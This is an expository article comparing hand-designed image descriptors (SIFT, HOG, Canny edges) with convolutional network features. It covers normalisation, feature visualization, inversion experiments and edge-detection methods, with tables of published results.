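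Clamping values at 0.2 takes one ReLU between two linear steps, because min(x, 0.2) = 0.2 − max(0, 0.2 − x). An input of 0.6 gives 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, and an input of 0.1 gives 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. HOG needs one more set of filters to split the blocks back into cells.

For their experiments, Mahendran and Vedaldi used the exact binning rules and modified layers where necessary. The results were numerically indistinguishable from those of a standard SIFT and HOG library.

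### Possible weights and trained weights

The construction proves that convolutional networks can approximate SIFT and HOG. This is a modest result by itself, since a large enough network can approximate almost any function. The more informative result is that the approximation uses only a few layers, nearly all of types that AlexNet also has. The construction does not show that training finds the weights it uses.

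One reason for doubt is that the filters in Mahendran and Vedaldi's construction are, as they point out, much sparser and simpler than those of trained networks. Each filter that gathers SIFT's cells into a block covers 4×4 cells and eight directions, so it has 128 weights, of which 127 are zero. A second-layer filter in AlexNet has 1,200 weights, and training can change all of them. Ordinary training does not specifically push nearly all of a filter's weights to exactly zero. The sparse filters also waste computing time in general-purpose network software, which multiplies by all the zeros.

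A network with different weights could still perform a similar computation. For example, it could mix the eight direction maps in one layer and separate them again in the next, and its filters would look nothing like the ones above.

### Learned filters in a handcrafted structure

*Local Handcrafted Features Are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2015) extends the comparison to a complete system for recognising actions in video. The system tracks points through 15 frames and computes HOG along each track, together with two histograms of motion, HOF and MBH. Lan and colleagues describe HOG as two gradient filters, eight direction filters with a plain ReLU, and a sum over a small region of space and time. They describe matching the results to visual words, which are typical patches, as another convolution with those patches as its filters. They conclude that such systems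 differ from networks mainly in how they get their weights.

Their description of the binning is looser than Mahendran and Vedaldi's because a plain ReLU has no offset. The plain ReLU spreads the gradient (3, 4) over four bins, as the last column of the table shows.

To test whether learning would improve the filters, Lan and colleagues kept the tracking, the filter sizes, the Fisher vectors and the linear classifier. They replaced the gradient and direction filters with ones learned from 200,000 tracks without labels. The learning method, independent subspace analysis, puts filters w<sub>k</sub> into groups and gives one output per group:

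p<sub>i</sub> = √(Σ (w<sub>k</sub> · x)²)

Here x is the piece of video and the sum runs over the filters in group i. If group i consisted of the horizontal and vertical gradient filters, p<sub>i</sub> would be the gradient magnitude. The method selects perpendicular filters that keep the total output small, which favours sparse outputs, as in Olshausen and Field's experiment. It tends to lose coarse detail, so Lan and colleagues added an equal number of principal components.

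The table gives the descriptors' mean accuracy on HMDB51, which has 6,766 clips of 51 actions, and UCF101, which has 13,320 clips of 101 actions. Optical flow is an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames.

| Input | Descriptor | HMDB51 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | HOG | 42.0% | 72.4% |
| Pixels | Learned filters across several frames | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Pixels | Learned single-frame filters, pooled over time | 44.3% | 73.5% |
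| Optical flow | HOF | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Optical flow | MBH | 52.4% | 81.4% |
| Optical flow | Learned filters across several frames | 46.2% | 79.6% |
| Optical flow | Learned single-frame filters, pooled over time | 59.5% | 84.8% |

The learned descriptor for pixels beat HOG by 10.4 points on HMDB51 and 7.6 on UCF101, and Lan and colleagues attribute this gain to learning within the same structure. But the learned filters cover several frames at once, whereas HOG processes each frame separately and then sums over time. When the learned filters were also limited to single frames, the gains shrank to 2.3 and 1.1 points, so most of the improvement over HOG came from filtering across frames.

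For optical flow, the best learned descriptor kept the pooling over time and beat MBH by 7.1 and 3.4 points. Learning the filters helped more with motion than with appearance. Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the two inputs change. The correlation between frames along a track was 0.80 for pixels but 0.28 for optical flow, so filters that covered several frames of flow were chaotic.

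The squares and square roots also differ from HOG's binning, so more than the filters changed. The choice of learning method seems to matter little. With appearance and motion combined, principal components alone reached 58.1% on HMDB51, independent subspace analysis alone reached 58.4%, and using both gave 61.5%.

Although learning started from a HOG-like structure, it did not produce HOG. The subspace filters were more complex than simple gradients and captured finer detail. Because they were learned from unlabelled video, the experiment does not show what training with labels would produce. Lan and colleagues chose not to train with labels because of the resources it would require and because earlier attempts to train classical pipelines end to end had brought no large gains.

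### Normalisation compared

SIFT and HOG cancel changes in contrast almost completely, but AlexNet's normalisation does not. If five adjacent channels each have a response of 10, AlexNet's formula reduces each to 5.8. Doubling the responses to 20 nearly doubles the output, to 11.1, but doubling them from 100 to 200 lowers it from 23.2 to 19.7. Dividing each response by the length of the vector of five responses would give the same output in all four cases.

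The layer also had a different aim, which was to make different filters compete for large responses at the same position. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes this as a form of the inhibition found between real neurons. Krizhevsky and his co-authors chose the formula's constants by testing them on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, the layer lowered the error of a four-layer network from 13% to 11%.

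Later networks mostly use a different formula, which subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

y = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Each channel has its own learned γ and β. The methods differ in which responses they use to compute μ and σ. In *Group Normalization*, Wu and He (2018) proposed using groups of channels and cited SIFT and HOG as precedents, since both normalise related numbers in groups. They compared four methods in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 32 images per processor. The errors below are based on the network's first choice of class.

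| Method | Responses normalised together | Does doubling all inputs change the output? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT and HOG | All directions in a few neighbouring cells | No, apart from small constants | – |
| AlexNet | Five adjacent channels at one position | Yes | – |
| Batch normalisation | One channel, over all positions and images in a batch | Yes, after training | 23.6% |
| Layer normalisation | All channels and positions of one image | No, apart from small constants | 25.3% |
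| Instance normalisation | One channel, over all positions of one image | No, apart from small constants | 28.4% |
| Group normalisation | A group of channels, over all positions of one image | No, apart from small constants | 24.1% |

Batch normalisation had the lowest error but is the least like HOG. After training, it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for each channel, so it no longer adapts to the contrast of a new image. Its advantage depends on large batches. With two images per processor, its error rose to 34.7%, while group normalisation's stayed at 24.1%.

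Group normalisation treats several channels together, as HOG does with directions, but it computes one mean and standard deviation per group for the whole image. If half of a photograph lies in shadow, the responses there stay weaker than in the sunlit half, whereas HOG's blocks would largely even them out. Normalising over the whole image also lets a strong response in one corner affect the output in another. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) describes this as a side channel that can carry information between distant positions.

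The groups are also less meaningful than HOG's histograms. Wu and He's method groups adjacent channels without checking what they detect. Wu and He argue that some channels belong together, such as a filter and its mirror image, which should have similar ranges of response. But the exact grouping seems to matter little, since the error stayed between 24.1% and 24.7% with anywhere from 2 to 64 groups. Splitting the channels into just two groups gave half of the largest improvement over layer normalisation.

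Classical and learned systems can each use local or global normalisation. *See the Difference* (2015) presents another version of HOG with derivatives, which normalises the whole descriptor because many applications no longer used blocks. The networks in *Fracking Deep Convolutional Image Descriptors* (2014), which output 128 numbers per patch to match SIFT, normalise locally. Each layer subtracts a Gaussian-weighted average of the surrounding 5×5 responses but, unlike SIFT, does not divide by the contrast.

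Networks can also do without normalisation layers. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) notes that VGG-16 has none, although it is much more accurate than AlexNet. Networks may need normalisation less than HOG does because training can adapt their later layers to changes in contrast, while HOG has only a linear classifier after it.

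Training does not necessarily produce normalisation in networks designed without it. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) describes networks in which separate units learn to subtract from and divide the responses of the others. These units had their own loss function, which rewarded a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they learned to perform the same function as layer normalisation. In networks without layer normalisation, the mean and variance did not meet these targets. However, a network could become insensitive to contrast without meeting them.

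## Feature visualization and inversion

Beyond the first layer, a filter's weights apply to the previous layer's channels instead of pixels, so displaying them as a small image reveals little about what the unit detects. Researchers use two methods to produce more informative images. In feature visualization, they search for an image that makes one unit respond strongly. In inversion, they try to reconstruct a photograph from all the numbers that a descriptor or layer produces for it. Both methods work for classical and learned features.

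### Maximising a unit's response

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced feature visualization in 2009. If f(x) is a unit's response to the image x, the method looks for

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise. Backpropagation finds how a small change in each pixel would change the response, and the program adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step without a penalty as x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x. This resembles the training rule, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The search finds only a local maximum, so different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

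The response of a single linear filter with weights w to an image x is Σ w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>. Doubling every pixel value doubles the response, so without a penalty there would be no best image. With the penalty R(x) = Σ x<sub>i</sub>², the best image is x = w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the filter. Feature visualization therefore extends the practice of displaying first-layer filters to deeper layers.

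Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) combine three methods to keep the generated image natural. One penalty keeps pixel values within a normal range, and another discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels. They also shift the image by a few random pixels at every step, which makes the result crisper. When they applied this to VGG-M, a network similar to AlexNet, the first layer gave coloured edges and blobs, and deeper layers gave increasingly complex patterns. They deliberately did not select units that were easy to interpret, and many of the deeper patterns had no clear meaning.

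The choice of penalty affects the picture. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce outside biases. It also describes newer methods that search for a text prompt instead of pixels and use an image generator to produce the picture. The generator presumably adds its own assumptions about what images look like.

A simpler alternative is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These dataset examples are real images, but much of their content has nothing to do with the unit's response. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two the unit detects, whereas a visualization might show only the eyes.

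Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced projections that combine the two approaches. Their method starts with a photograph that strongly activates a unit and records which position supplied the maximum in each pooling window. It then passes the unit's response back through the layers to the pixels, using these records to return each value to the position it came from. The result shows which parts of the photograph caused the response. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the method copies the layout from the photograph instead of inferring it from the unit's output. A sharp outline in a projection is therefore weak evidence that the unit encodes that outline.

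### Polysemantic units

Some units, called polysemantic units, respond to several unrelated patterns. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its visualizations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle property that all three share. Polysemantic units make a network's weights hard to interpret, because the weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

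Classical descriptors avoid this problem by design. Each number in a SIFT descriptor measures gradients in one direction in one cell. Many different objects can still produce the same value.

Olah and colleagues suspect that networks represent more features than they have units by spreading features over several units. If so, researchers should look for combinations of units rather than single ones. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting a layer's responses as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set, much as Olshausen and Field's program did with patches of photographs. To identify the troublesome units automatically, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures of how clear a unit's theme is and how many distinct meanings its examples have, and compares these measures with people's judgements.

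### Visualizations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with how they process photographs. In one experiment they added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose unit F detects feathers and unit D detects doughnuts. A further unit E, which they trained for the purpose, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

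```
B = ReLU(D - k·E)
C = ReLU(F - k·(1 - E))
A = B + C
```

For a photograph, E = 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E = 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues rewired the whole last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualizations show any picture, including the Mona Lisa.

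A second trick works without a detector for synthetic images. Visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph, so a unit with a large negative bias can stay inactive on all photographs but still largely determine the visualization. Geirhos and colleagues used such units to give all 512 channels of a layer in ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

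Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, which contains no deliberate traps. They made a visualization for each output category and compared each layer's responses to it with that layer's responses to photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is that between photographs of different categories. The visualizations scored about 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In these layers, the responses to a cat visualization were no more similar to the responses to a cat photograph than the responses to a pizza photograph were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

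This result is a serious problem for visualizations of whole categories. The test covered only the output layer, so it is weaker evidence about early units such as edge detectors, which are only a few layers from the pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images with the highest and lowest responses are not enough to predict a unit's other responses, even if the unit is known to be a simple weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant. Take two units that each look at two neighbouring pixels, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, with values from 0 to 1:

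```
                              f = 0.5 - 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2    g = 0.1 - 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2
dark left, bright right                 1.0                          1.0
bright left, dark right                 0.0                          0.0
both bright                             0.5                          0.9
both dark                               0.5                          0.1
```

Units f and g both respond most to the same edge and least to its mirror image, but f measures the difference between the two pixels, while g mostly measures the brightness of the right-hand one. A penalty on pixel values can distinguish units this simple, but it isn't guaranteed to work for networks in general. Testing the units on a uniformly bright patch also distinguishes them.

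### Tests with people

Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could use feature visualizations to predict which images would activate a unit. Participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when they instead saw photographs that strongly activated the unit.

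Visualizations should have an advantage when the task is to identify exactly what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by placing a grey or coloured square over one of two parts of a photograph. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the unit strongly. They were right 60% of the time with no guidance, 68% with visualizations and 66–67% with other guides, such as strongly activating photographs. The visualizations helped a little, about as much as the photographs did.

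Both experiments used InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first kind of test to nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses. Photographs were a better guide than visualizations for every network, with scores of around 80%. A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks had better visualizations than the ordinary version, but photographs were still a much better guide.

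The test was also relatively easy, because participants chose between the photographs with the very highest and very lowest responses. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy fell almost to chance with visualizations as a guide, and it also fell sharply with photographs as a guide. People may therefore recognise what activates a unit most without understanding how it usually responds.

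Part of the success in these tests may not reflect understanding, because participants also saw weakly activating images and could sometimes find the answer by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 study, at 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32's score was further above its new baseline.

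Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test that participants could not pass by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw a visualization of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in them. They then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single units. Scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where 50 is chance. People can evidently learn something about features from this combined evidence, although the experiment cannot show how much the visualizations contributed. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. In a second task, where they described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest score in the clicking task.

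Newer visualization methods do better in some tests. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced the MACO method and repeated the test with covered photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the type of visualization significantly affected the 174 participants' accuracy. That experiment used only output units, which represent named categories and are easier to understand than hidden units.

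*VITAL* (2025) also covers hidden units. In a study with 58 participants, its visualizations matched words, photographs and people's own descriptions better than those of earlier methods. This shows the pictures are easier to recognise, but a recognisable picture can still give a false impression of how the network processes photographs.

### Combining visualizations with other evidence

Supporters of feature visualization do not recommend using it alone. Olah and colleagues argue that visualizations and dataset examples make up for each other's weaknesses. Everything in a visualization is there because it raised the response, which gives evidence of cause. Dataset examples show what activates the unit in practice and may reveal a second kind of pattern. For units that detect curves, they add five more checks:

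- drawing artificial test images
- rotating photographs to see whether the response passes from one unit to the next
- reading the weights that feed into the unit
- finding out which later units use its output
- writing replacement weights by hand

These extra checks answer much of the criticism. Artificial images would distinguish the two-pixel units f and g, and inspecting the weights would reveal the doughnut circuit. The checks are harder to apply in deep layers, where people can't easily draw every relevant variation of something like a dog's head.

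Geirhos and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods, including dataset examples. They add that someone who controls the network can manipulate the dataset examples too. A visualization that shows a curve or a corner therefore doesn't prove that a unit works like a classical detector, but it is a reason to test whether it does.

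### HOGgles and the false alarms of HOG detectors

Inversion examines a whole representation instead of one unit. In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues used it to find out why HOG-based detectors made strange mistakes, such as detecting a car in a lake. They published the work in 2013 as HOGgles.

Many images have the same HOG descriptor, so no formula can recover the original. HOGgles uses two dictionaries with about 1,000 entries each, which it learns from around a million image patches. Entry i consists of a small picture U<sub>i</sub> and a matching piece of HOG descriptor V<sub>i</sub>. Given a descriptor y, the program looks for a few coefficients α<sub>i</sub> such that

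y ≈ Σ α<sub>i</sub>V<sub>i</sub>

and then builds the image with the same coefficients:

x = Σ α<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>

Vondrick and colleagues asked people to sort the HOG reconstructions into 20 categories. They were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With the usual HOG diagrams, which draw the gradient directions in each cell as short lines, they were right 19.1% of the time. Even doctoral students in computer vision reached only 23.3% with the diagrams.

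When the researchers inverted the descriptors of confident false alarms, the reconstructions looked like the objects that the detector had reported. The patch of lake, for example, looked like a car when reconstructed from its HOG descriptor. This can happen because HOG's contrast normalisation amplifies faint gradients. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, the background looks black to a person, but the reconstruction shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair.

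Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these errors and that more data or a better classifier probably wouldn't fix them. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), a longer account of the work, limits the conclusion to these errors, since detectors make many other kinds. The reconstructions are also biased evidence, because the detector selected patches whose descriptors resembled those of cars, and a dictionary learned from photographs would naturally turn such descriptors into car-like pictures.

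Vondrick and colleagues used people as the classifier, having 25 of them judge each of several thousand HOG reconstructions. The viewers did about as well as the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on images of people. They outperformed it most on cats. When they saw the original patches instead, they recognised chairs almost perfectly. The detector thus seemed to be using most of the information in the reconstructions. But HOGgles loses some of the information in HOG, so the experiment may underestimate what a better classifier could achieve with HOG.

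### Inversion by gradient descent

The method for which Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote SIFT and HOG as network layers needs no dictionary. Let Φ(x) be the representation of an image x, and Φ<sub>0</sub> the representation of the photograph to be recovered. Starting from noise, the method adjusts the pixels to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ<sub>0</sub>‖² / ‖Φ<sub>0</sub>‖² + λ<sub>α</sub> Σ |x<sub>i,j</sub>|<sup>α</sup> + λ<sub>V</sub> Σ ((x<sub>i,j+1</sub> − x<sub>i,j</sub>)² + (x<sub>i+1,j</sub> − x<sub>i,j</sub>)²)<sup>β/2</sup>

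apart from a constant that adjusts the scale of the image. The first term measures how far the representation is from the target. The second keeps pixel values, measured from the image's mean, within a reasonable range. With α = 6, doubling a pixel's value multiplies its penalty by 64, so extreme values become very costly.

The third term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. If brightness rises by 100 levels along a row, the penalty with β = 1 is 100 whether the rise is one jump of 100 or ten steps of 10. With β = 2, the penalty is 10,000 for the jump but only 1,000 for the steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes when they inverted network layers, while β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

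They tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs and repeated the tests in 2016 after revising the penalties and the error measure. Dense SIFT computes SIFT descriptors on a regular grid.

| Representation | Inversion method | Error, 2014 | Error, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgles | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| HOG | Gradient descent | 28.1% | 36.6% |
| HOG with votes shared between directions | Gradient descent | 10.7% | 11.6% |
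| Dense SIFT | Gradient descent | 10.9% | 9.4% |

These errors measure how closely the reconstruction's descriptor matches the target descriptor, not how closely the pixels match. Gradient descent tries to improve this match directly, while HOGgles does not. A low error does not mean that the representation preserves the image. If a descriptor recorded only average brightness, for example, a plain grey square could match it perfectly.

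Sharing votes between directions made HOG much easier to invert. Standard binning in this HOG variant puts a gradient at 53 degrees entirely in the 60-degree bin, along with every other angle from 50 to 70 degrees. With sharing, about a third of the vote goes to the 40-degree bin and two-thirds to the 60-degree bin, so the proportions reveal the angle. Part of the improvement may come from an easier search, because under standard binning a small change in angle usually leaves the descriptor unchanged, and gradient descent has no slope to follow.

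Dense SIFT gave clearly more detailed reconstructions than HOG with shared votes, although their errors were similar. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the difference in detail to HOG's heavier normalisation, which discards more of the image.

### What successive layers lose

Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet. They used a stronger smoothness penalty for the deeper layers, which made the reconstructions easier to interpret but raised the errors.

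| Layer | Error | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 10.0% | Almost identical to the photograph |
| Convolution 2 | 12.4% | Faithful |
| Convolution 3 | 14.4% | Faithful, slightly fuzzy |
| Convolution 4 | 13.3% | Faithful, fuzzier |
| Convolution 5 | 25.7% | Still recognisable as the same scene, with less detail |
| Fully connected 1 | 18.6% | Similar parts in a changed arrangement |
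| Fully connected 2 | 17.1% | Similar parts, some repeated |
| Fully connected 3 | 8.5% | Loose sketch with repeated parts |

The last layer has the lowest error in matching its 1,000 values but the least faithful reconstruction, because many different images produce similar values. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the last layers showed several flamingos, or parts of them, in different positions and sizes.

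In the 2016 experiments, Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the search from different starting noise to find which changes to an image have little effect on a layer's output. For a photograph of a spoonbill, reconstructions from a late convolutional layer of VGG-16 showed birds with slightly different leg positions. For an abstract painting, the texture stayed the same, but the positions of corners and the colours of individual patches changed. When the search used suitable penalties, AlexNet assigned more than 80% of reconstructions from most layers to the same category as the original photograph, so the changes made little difference to classification.

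### Learned inverters

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict a photograph from its features. Training minimised the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels, so the best prediction is the average of all photographs that could have produced those features. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 200, the network should predict 100. Blurred areas in the prediction therefore show where the features leave the image uncertain.

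Because this method aims at pixel accuracy, it did much better by that measure. On HOG, its error was 0.24, compared with 0.61 for HOGgles and 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient descent method, where 1 is the average distance between two different photographs. HOGgles and gradient descent are about equally far from the original pixels, even though gradient descent matches the descriptor far better.

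The inverter's error on SIFT was 0.28, slightly higher than on HOG. This does not contradict the earlier result for dense SIFT, because Dosovitskiy and Brox used descriptors only at the distinctive points that SIFT's detector found.

A learned inverter can also fill in information the features do not contain. The HOG and SIFT descriptors came from greyscale images, but the reconstructions often had green grass and blue skies. The inverter also recovered dark and bright regions from HOG. Making the input image ten times brighter or darker hardly changed the result, so the inverter did not rely on traces of absolute brightness in the descriptor. It had learned which brightness levels and colours usually go with particular edge patterns.

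Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and approximate positions even from AlexNet's last layer. When they recoloured a red apple green or blue, the reconstruction had the right colour each time. More of this information came from the many small category scores than from the highest ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from these layers had lost colour and position. Their search accepts an approximate match, so it may miss small differences in the scores that a trained inverter can use.

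The pixel error roughly doubled between the last convolution layer and the first fully connected layer. To find out whether the network's structure or its training caused the losses, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet and the inverter together to reproduce images. Reconstructions from the deeper layers then had much lower error, and those from the fifth convolution layer were nearly perfect. Much of the loss in the ordinary network therefore comes from training it to classify, not from its layers' limited capacity.

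### Position, colour, contrast and contour

The inversion experiments allow a rough comparison between the classical descriptors and AlexNet:

| Property | HOG | SIFT | AlexNet's convolution layers | AlexNet's fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Roughly to within a cell, 8 pixels wide in these tests | Roughly to within a cell | Kept, with growing blur | Only rough positions of large objects |
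| Colour | Not recorded | Not recorded | Kept | Recoverable with a learned inverter |
| Contrast | Mostly removed by normalisation | Mostly removed, but reconstructions keep more detail than HOG's | Largely kept | Light and dark areas recoverable, fine detail lost |
| Contour | Kept, with directions rounded to the nearest bin | Kept in more detail | Kept, with growing blur | Rough outlines and object parts |

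HOG and SIFT discard the same properties, including colour, from every image because their designers decided in advance what would be irrelevant. AlexNet discards information more gradually. It keeps colour, which can help to distinguish categories, as well as some information that seems unnecessary for naming an object. Even the features in its deepest layers are less invariant to colour and position than one might expect from a network trained only to classify.

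### Crafted collisions

Inversion suggests that similar descriptors come from similar photographs, but this holds only for ordinary images. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite 2011 work by Tatu, Lauze and colleagues, who could make any two images nearly identical in SIFT space by adding specially designed noise. Vondrick and colleagues describe the same work as a study of images with identical HOG descriptors.

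The descriptors' formulas help explain why this is possible. Normalisation removes contrast, so even a very faint pattern on an otherwise flat patch determines the whole descriptor. Fine patterns can also outweigh smooth shading. Suppose brightness rises by one level per pixel from left to right. The horizontal gradient, which is the pixel on the right minus the pixel on the left, is then 2 everywhere. Adding faint horizontal stripes that change brightness by 0, 3, 0 and −3 levels in successive rows makes the vertical gradient 6 or −6 in every second row, three times as strong as the horizontal gradient. Most of the votes then go to vertical directions, although a person would barely notice the stripes. An attacker can choose a different pattern for each cell, and many patterns give the same totals.

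Adversarial examples exploit a similar weakness in networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible noise can make a network assign an image to any chosen category. In both cases, a change that people hardly see moves the representation a long way. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that inversion can still succeed because such noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images, and their penalties steer the search away from it. When they greatly weakened the penalties for AlexNet, the search still matched the target features accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

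## Edge and boundary detection

A gradient filter gives a number at every pixel, and an edge detector has to decide which pixels lie on an outline. Classical detectors do this in a fixed series of steps, including thinning and linking edges. InceptionV1 contains units that respond to edges, lines and object boundaries, but published studies of it describe nothing like the thinning and linking steps. Networks trained specifically to find boundaries score far higher than classical detectors, yet most still rely on a hand-designed thinning step.

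### Sobel filtering

The Sobel filter is the simple 3×3 gradient filter with its middle weights doubled. It comes in two versions, which measure horizontal and vertical changes in brightness:

```
 horizontal          vertical
 -1   0   1        -1  -2  -1
 -2   0   2         0   0   0
 -1   0   1         1   2   1
```

The horizontal Sobel filter combines two smaller filters. The row (−1, 0, 1) takes the difference between the left and right pixels, and the column (1, 2, 1) averages three neighbouring rows to reduce noise, with the most weight on the middle one. The column's weights have the same proportions as a rough Gaussian (¼, ½, ¼), so the Sobel filter is a crude Gaussian derivative.

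A Sobel edge detector computes the gradient magnitude from the horizontal and vertical outputs and marks every pixel where the magnitude exceeds a threshold. The example below shows one row of an image with a slightly blurred vertical edge. All the rows are the same, so the vertical output is zero.

```
brightness    10   10   10   40  120  180  200  200  200
magnitude           0  120  440  560  320   80    0
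```

A threshold of 300 marks three pixels side by side, although there is only one edge. A threshold of 500 marks a single pixel, but it would miss the same edge at half the contrast.

### The Canny detector

Canny (1986), in *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, began with three requirements. A detector should miss few real edges and mark few false ones, it should mark edges close to their true position, and it should respond only once to each edge. He expressed the first two as formulas for a filter f(x) that extends from −W to W and meets a step in brightness of height A, in noise of strength n<sub>0</sub>:

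signal-to-noise ratio = (A/n<sub>0</sub>) · |∫<sub>−W</sub><sup>0</sup> f(x) dx| / √(∫ f(x)² dx)

localisation = (A/n<sub>0</sub>) · |f′(0)| / √(∫ f′(x)² dx)

Localisation is the reciprocal of the typical distance between the marked edge and the true one. The best filter by these two measures alone subtracts the total brightness on one side from that on the other. On a noisy edge, however, its output has many sharp peaks close together, and a program cannot identify which one is the edge. Canny therefore also fixed the average distance between noise peaks as a fraction of the filter's width. The best filter under all three requirements is close to the first derivative of a Gaussian.

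Making the filter w times wider multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √w but divides the localisation accuracy by √w. A filter four times as wide thus has twice the signal-to-noise ratio but typically misplaces edges by twice the distance.

The resulting detector has four steps:

1. **Smooth.** The program blurs the image with a Gaussian.
2. **Differentiate.** It computes the horizontal and vertical derivatives, often with Sobel filters, and from them the gradient's magnitude and direction.
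3. **Thin.** It compares each pixel's magnitude with the magnitudes just ahead of it and just behind it along the gradient direction, and sets the pixel to zero unless it is larger than both. This is non-maximum suppression. In the Sobel example, only the pixel with 560 survives.
4. **Link.** It applies two thresholds, a method called hysteresis. Pixels above the high threshold are edges, and so are pixels above the low threshold that connect to them through other such pixels.

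If the magnitudes along a thinned edge are 130, 90, 110, 80, 120 and 95, a single threshold of 100 leaves three isolated pixels. With a high threshold of 100 and a low threshold of 40, the whole edge survives, while a faint edge with magnitudes between 60 and 90 disappears because no part of it reaches 100. Canny set the high threshold at two to three times the low one. Double thresholding connects only pixels that touch, so joining fragments across a gap requires other methods.

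Canny's full design also used filters of several widths. It first marked the edges found by the narrowest filter, then added an edge from a wider filter only where that filter responded much more strongly than the edges already marked would cause it to. Common versions generally use a single width.

### From edges to object boundaries

Even a perfect edge detector would not find the outlines of objects. *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2004) defines an edge as an abrupt change in a simple property such as brightness, and a boundary as a contour separating pixels that belong to different objects or surfaces. The Canny detector marks many edges inside a striped shirt, where there is no boundary. It can also miss the boundary between two textures of similar average brightness.

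Their detector draws a small circle around each pixel and divides it in half along a diameter. It makes a histogram of each half, g and h, and measures how much they differ:

χ²(g, h) = ½ Σ (g<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>)² / (g<sub>i</sub> + h<sub>i</sub>)

The program divides a circle along a diameter and compares the histograms of the two halves. The difference is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no overlap. If the circle contains several narrow black and white stripes, both halves are about half black and half white, so the difference is close to 0 despite the strong edges. If one half is 80% dark and the other 20% dark, the difference is 0.36. The program repeats the comparison for eight orientations of the diameter.

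The program compares histograms of brightness, colour and texture. For texture, it applies 13 filters at every pixel: six pairs of elongated oriented filters and a spot filter. It groups the resulting lists of 13 numbers into clusters called textons, labels each pixel with its nearest texton, and compares the histograms of labels.

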